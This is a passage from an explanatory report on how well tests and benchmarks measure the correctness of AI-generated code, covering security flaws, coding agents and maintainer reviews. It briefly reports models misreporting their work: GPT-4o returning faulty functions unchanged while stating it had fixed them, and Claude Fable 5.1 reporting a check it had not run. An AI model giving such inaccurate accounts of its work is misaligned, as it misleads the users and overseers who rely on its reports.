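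Agreement among a model's programs was weaker evidence. When the programs always agreed on an MBPP task, an average of 19% of their outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% across all MBPP tasks. For HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

Using more programs per task exposed more of the faulty tasks. With GPT-4o, two programs exposed 33% of those in HumanEval and 40% of those in MBPP, ten exposed about 70% and 72%, and fifty exposed about 82% and 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 made less difference. It raised detection by only three points on MBPP and did not improve it on HumanEval.

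The averages don't show the large differences between models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, gives results for each model. The HumanEval results for three models are below, with the bound calculated from the incoherence.

| Model | Error | Incoherence | Lower bound on error | Faulty tasks detected |
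|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made the fewest mistakes of the three models, but it repeated them so consistently that the method missed most of them. Using programs from different models might help, but not always, because all six models in the nested-brackets example made the same mistake.

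Ranking the 16 models by how often each model's programs disagreed with one another gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass rate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that this disagreement, which they call incoherence, can reliably replace an oracle for comparing models. Their conclusion is too strong for models that are both capable and consistent, because a model that always wrote the same wrong program would get a perfect score.

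The claim that the method never gives a false alarm also depends on each input having only one correct output. If a task asks for any route through a maze, or leaves a detail open, two correct programs can give different outputs. The difference then shows that the request has more than one reading, which a developer may still want to know.

### Requirements that the tests leave out

A program can pass every test, give the same output as every other sample and still lack something its users need, because nobody wrote that need down. Project maintainers may reject a passing patch for reasons that no test covers. Security is the best-measured of these unwritten needs.

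*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report. The study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks from two benchmarks, with each task designed around a known type of security flaw. Depending on the model and benchmark, 83% to 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw.

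Treating security as one more behavioural check would therefore lower the pass rate by between 47 and 71 points. The compile rate would not change, so the gap would widen by the same amount.

Checkmarx, which initiated and funded the study, sells tools for finding such security flaws, so it benefits from results like these. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page, the researchers kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. The page also describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers. On that reading, about 20% to 34% of all answers were both working and secure.

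In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an older model on SusVibes, one of the two benchmarks. They built its 186 tasks from real projects, and each request describes only the feature, without mentioning security. In an example from the paper's earlier version (2025), an agent has to add a function for copying code repositories. One set of tests checks that copying works, and another checks that the function refuses unsafe options. When an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the benchmark, 79.3% of the solutions that passed the tests of whether the feature worked were insecure. The agent produced a solution that was both correct and secure for only 11.8% of tasks.

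These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the benchmarks use tasks selected because a flaw is easy to introduce. But they show how much a pass rate can depend on which requirements the tests cover. A program that copies repositories correctly for its owner passes a fair test of copying, even if an attacker could use it to run commands.

Kabanov's study also suggests that the models can often identify the missing requirement. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. A general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on tasks in real projects. Having the model list possible attacks before writing the code raised the share of answers that both worked and were secure to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computation as writing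 the code alone.

*SecureVibe* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research and two other universities, likewise traces the problem to planning and testing. Agents that wrote working but insecure solutions were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the hidden risks. Training that targeted these steps improved security and also raised the share of SusVibes tasks with working solutions by 13.6 percentage points.

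## Agents and complete programs

Most of the results so far come from models that write a program once or revise it a fixed number of times. A coding agent decides when to run its code, what to change and when to stop. Agents also handle larger tasks, from fixing code in an existing repository (the files that make up a software project) to writing a complete program.

### How the agent loop works

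An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. The two work in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and the record of its work so far, then writes a command, such as one that edits a file or runs a program.
2. The software carries out the command.
3. The software adds the output, including any error messages, to the record.
4. The model writes another command or submits its work.

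Suppose an agent writes `second_largest` without the length check and without removing duplicates. When it runs the function on [7], Python stops with an error message that shows the failing line. A crash on a permitted input is a fault whatever the task is, so the agent can add the check. It then runs the function on [9, 9, 5] and gets 9. The output doesn't show that this is wrong, so the agent will notice only if it expects 5. If it has misread the task as asking for the second item from the top, the 9 will seem to confirm that the program works.

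The loop should therefore remove crashes more readily than misunderstandings, which fits the earlier agent results. Most of the GPU kernels that compiled but failed returned wrong values, and very few crashed. GPT-5's Cangjie agent still had a wide gap on classes.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

An agent can also correct wrong results if it has an oracle to consult. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing program's executable, the compiled version that a user runs, as the oracle. The agent receives the executable and the program's documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any language, along with a script that builds it. It can run the executable on any input, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. The benchmark covers 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and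 the FFmpeg video software, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

A separate agent wrote the tests by running the original programs and recording what they did. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program, and the agents being evaluated never see them. Some early tests checked little more than whether a program finished normally. Before quality control, a dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of the tests. Automatic checks for weak tests cut this to 3.7%, and the team deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

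The main score is the share of tasks fully resolved, meaning the new program passes every test. None of the nine models in the original paper resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on a more lenient measure, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks.

Of 1,800 attempts, 207 (11.5%) passed at least three-quarters of their tests, so at least that share produced a program that built and ran. Because the behavioural pass rate was zero, the gap equals the compile rate, so it is at least 11.5 points and probably much wider.

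Passing every test is a strict standard for a large program. If each of 770 tests had an independent 99.5% chance of passing, a program would pass them all only about 2% of the time. Real tests are not independent, since one bug can make many of them fail. The share of tests passed is a lenient measure, because a program with a serious flaw can still score highly. It also differs from the share of features that work, because some features have more tests than others.

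Small bugs can separate the two scores, as they did for cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. Claude Opus 4.7's version failed 19 tests. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* traces the failures to two small bugs, one of which made the program treat capital and lower-case letters in colour names as different. GPT-5.5 passed every test for cmatrix at both of its highest reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. This made cmatrix the first resolved task. Lieret (2026) announced the result in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* on 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, which had reported no resolved tasks. At these settings, according to BestHub, GPT-5.5 also passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 tasks, or 13% of the total. The May scores probably understate what newer models can do.

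In 98.1% of the original attempts, the agent submitted before reaching the limit of six hours or 1,000 steps. GPT 5.4 used a median of only 17 commands and usually wrote nearly all its code in one step. In 39.5% of its attempts, it never modified a file after creating it. An agent gains little from an oracle it rarely queries. Querying it more is not enough either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, which used 157.

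Some tasks may also be unfair. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 and found no tests that use an undocumented option. Critics dispute this for at least one program, seqtk, saying that its tests use two commands missing from the documentation. The benchmark also counts the original program's bugs as correct behaviour, so an agent must reproduce them to get full marks.

### Small changes to existing projects

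Agents that work on an existing project can usually run its tests, but those tests may not cover the behaviour that needs to change. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (April 2026), Chong, Ahmed and colleagues measured how often such tests accept wrong code. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to redo 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects. The changes were small, with a median of 4 lines for bug fixes and 15 for new features.

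Each model received the relevant file and a description of the change and had one attempt, rather than working as an agent. The researchers ran the project's test suite where they could. Two PhD students also inspected every change, comparing it with the human version and tracing how it would handle relevant inputs.

The table covers the seven projects that have test suites. The last column is a minimum, calculated by assuming that every correct change passed.

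| Model | Test suites run | Suites passed | Changes judged correct | Wrong changes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 | 124 (86.7%) | 60 | At least 64 |
| Ministral3 | 117 | 84 (71.8%) | 30 | At least 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98 | 77 (78.6%) | 43 | At least 34 |

More than half of GPT-4o's passing changes were therefore wrong. The difference was greatest in FFmpeg, where its code passed all 56 test suites that the researchers ran. The reviewers judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passes were for incorrect changes.

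Many of the original bug fixes had come without a new test, so the faulty code already passed the suite, as did any change that left the fault in place. Eight of GPT-4o's answers for FFmpeg changed nothing. In another project, it returned three faulty functions unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed them. Other changes were incomplete. One memory leak needed corrections in two places, and GPT-4o made only the first.

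These models are old or small, and an agent with several attempts would probably have fixed many of their compilation errors. But rerunning the same tests would not have revealed the wrong changes that had already passed them. An agent needs a test that fails on the old code before it can get useful evidence about a fix.

### What maintainers reject

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR studied whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where an agent's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by five models without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

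Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their pass rates on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

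It would be wrong to add 24 points to the gap, because maintainers also reject code that works. METR asked them to choose between three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the fix does not solve the issue or contains a bug.
- **Breaks other code:** the fix damages another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** the fix is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two are behavioural failures. METR charts the breakdown without giving exact shares, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as describing functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The tests therefore overstated how often the fixes worked, but by less than the headline difference.

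The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional faults among its passing fixes. Many fixes went from failing the tests to having only quality problems with Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. For this reason, METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

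Results for newer models show why function and style need separate scores. Snorkel AI (2026) reports two solve rates for its Senior SWE-bench. The basic rate leaves out taste and design preference, and the "tasteful" rate includes them.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
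| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic rate and last on the tasteful rate. Someone who read only the tasteful rate could mistake a difference in style for a difference in whether the code works.

Evidence from everyday projects is mixed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Hindi and colleagues on agents' pull requests (changes proposed for review). Functional failures were the main problem among rejected requests that had review comments, but most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines. Accepted changes can also behave incorrectly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that agents wrote to speed up code. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

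Projects do not seem to undo agents' work unusually often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and changes by Devin at about 1.3 times that rate. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. These results are reassuring about serious faults that users notice quickly, but less informative about silent ones. Agents may also have received easier tasks than people did.

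### Finding a fault that nothing reveals

An agent without adequate tests can write its own. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, examined whether models can write tests that expose a hidden fault. They collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 contest problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They left out programs that crash, because those faults are too easy to detect.

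A model receives the problem and the faulty program, and must supply a test consisting of an input and the expected output. The test counts as fault-exposing if the input is allowed, a correct program gives the expected output, and the faulty program does not. For the faulty `second_largest`, a test with [9, 9, 5] exposes the mistake, but a valid test with [3, 9, 5] does not.

In the first three rows below, the model starts with the information that the program is faulty, but in the last row it must first determine whether there is a fault.

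| Requirement | Average of 12 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is valid | 86.4% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| The input also makes the faulty program go wrong | 63.8% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| The expected output is also right | 61.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| The model also recognises that there is a fault | 49.9% | 75.1% | 15.6% |

The average falls by nearly 23 points between the first two rows but by less than three between the second and third. Models that found a revealing input nearly always gave the right output for it. Choosing the input was therefore the main difficulty on these problems, which come with full descriptions. Even the right input would not help the agent in the earlier example, however, because it misreads its task.

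Models that were good at writing programs were not always good at finding faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems, more than any other model, but exposed only 48.0% of the faults when it first had to decide whether a program had a fault. GPT-OSS-120B solved 67.1% of the problems and exposed 65.9% of the faults.

Bansal and colleagues then asked 11 models to repair the programs, telling them that each contained a fault. Without a test, the average repair rate was 58.6%. It fell to 51.8% when the models first wrote their own test, and to 55.9% when they received one from the earlier experiment. Many of these tests did not expose the fault, and a misleading test can direct a repair to the wrong place. Where both kinds of test were sound, models did about as well with their own test (64.2% of programs repaired) as with none (63.9%).

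An agent that writes some tests, sees them pass and submits its work therefore has only weak evidence that the program is right. If the agent exposed half of its silent faults and repaired 64% of those, it would remove about a third of the total. A gap of 12 points would then shrink to about 8, provided that the agent did not also break correct programs. CycleGen's self-written tests narrowed its gap by only about 1.5 points.

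Agents may do better than this estimate. The faults in VIBEPASS come from difficult problems, and the benchmark measures reasoning alone, whereas an agent can also run code. It could write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with the original program's on thousands of random inputs. This would help it find an input that exposes the fault, the step where the models' performance dropped most, but it would not reveal a mistake that both programs share.

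### What agents achieve with good tests

With thorough tests and enough time, agents can now reproduce large programs almost exactly. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

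ProgramBench's strict rule would count gotree as unresolved because of the one failed test. The result is still far better than most of Opus 4.7's results on ProgramBench, but the conditions were very different. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, and its designers selected tasks they knew were feasible. The two benchmarks also use different programs, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

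Models may also remember the original code, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memory is unlikely to be the main reason they succeeded, though it may have helped.

Progress on new applications has been fast too. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues gave models written specifications for 100 web applications. A separate agent then used the finished applications in a browser and checked more than 10,000 steps. The best model in the paper scored 58%. In June 2026, Vals AI reported in *Claude Fable 5* that the model of that name had scored 90.35% on the benchmark, where no model had passed 20% six months earlier. These checks depend on detailed specifications, which many real requests lack.

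Hardly any measurable failures remain on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on 1 September, and Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. The score doesn't show how many of the passing fixes a maintainer would find faulty. METR's review covered only weaker models, so its rejection rate may not apply to Opus 5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular fix can be too strict, so some of the remaining 3% may not be the model's fault.

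The failures of a newer model fit the same pattern. Aich, a researcher at Snorkel AI, found that Claude Fable 5.1 did best when the environment gave it feedback, such as an error or a failed check. It did worse when the right answer depended on a convention that nothing in the environment revealed. In other cases, the model had a nearly correct solution but reported a check that it had not run. The software around the agent could prevent this by running the check itself before accepting the work. An unstated convention is harder to handle, because someone has to tell the agent what it is.
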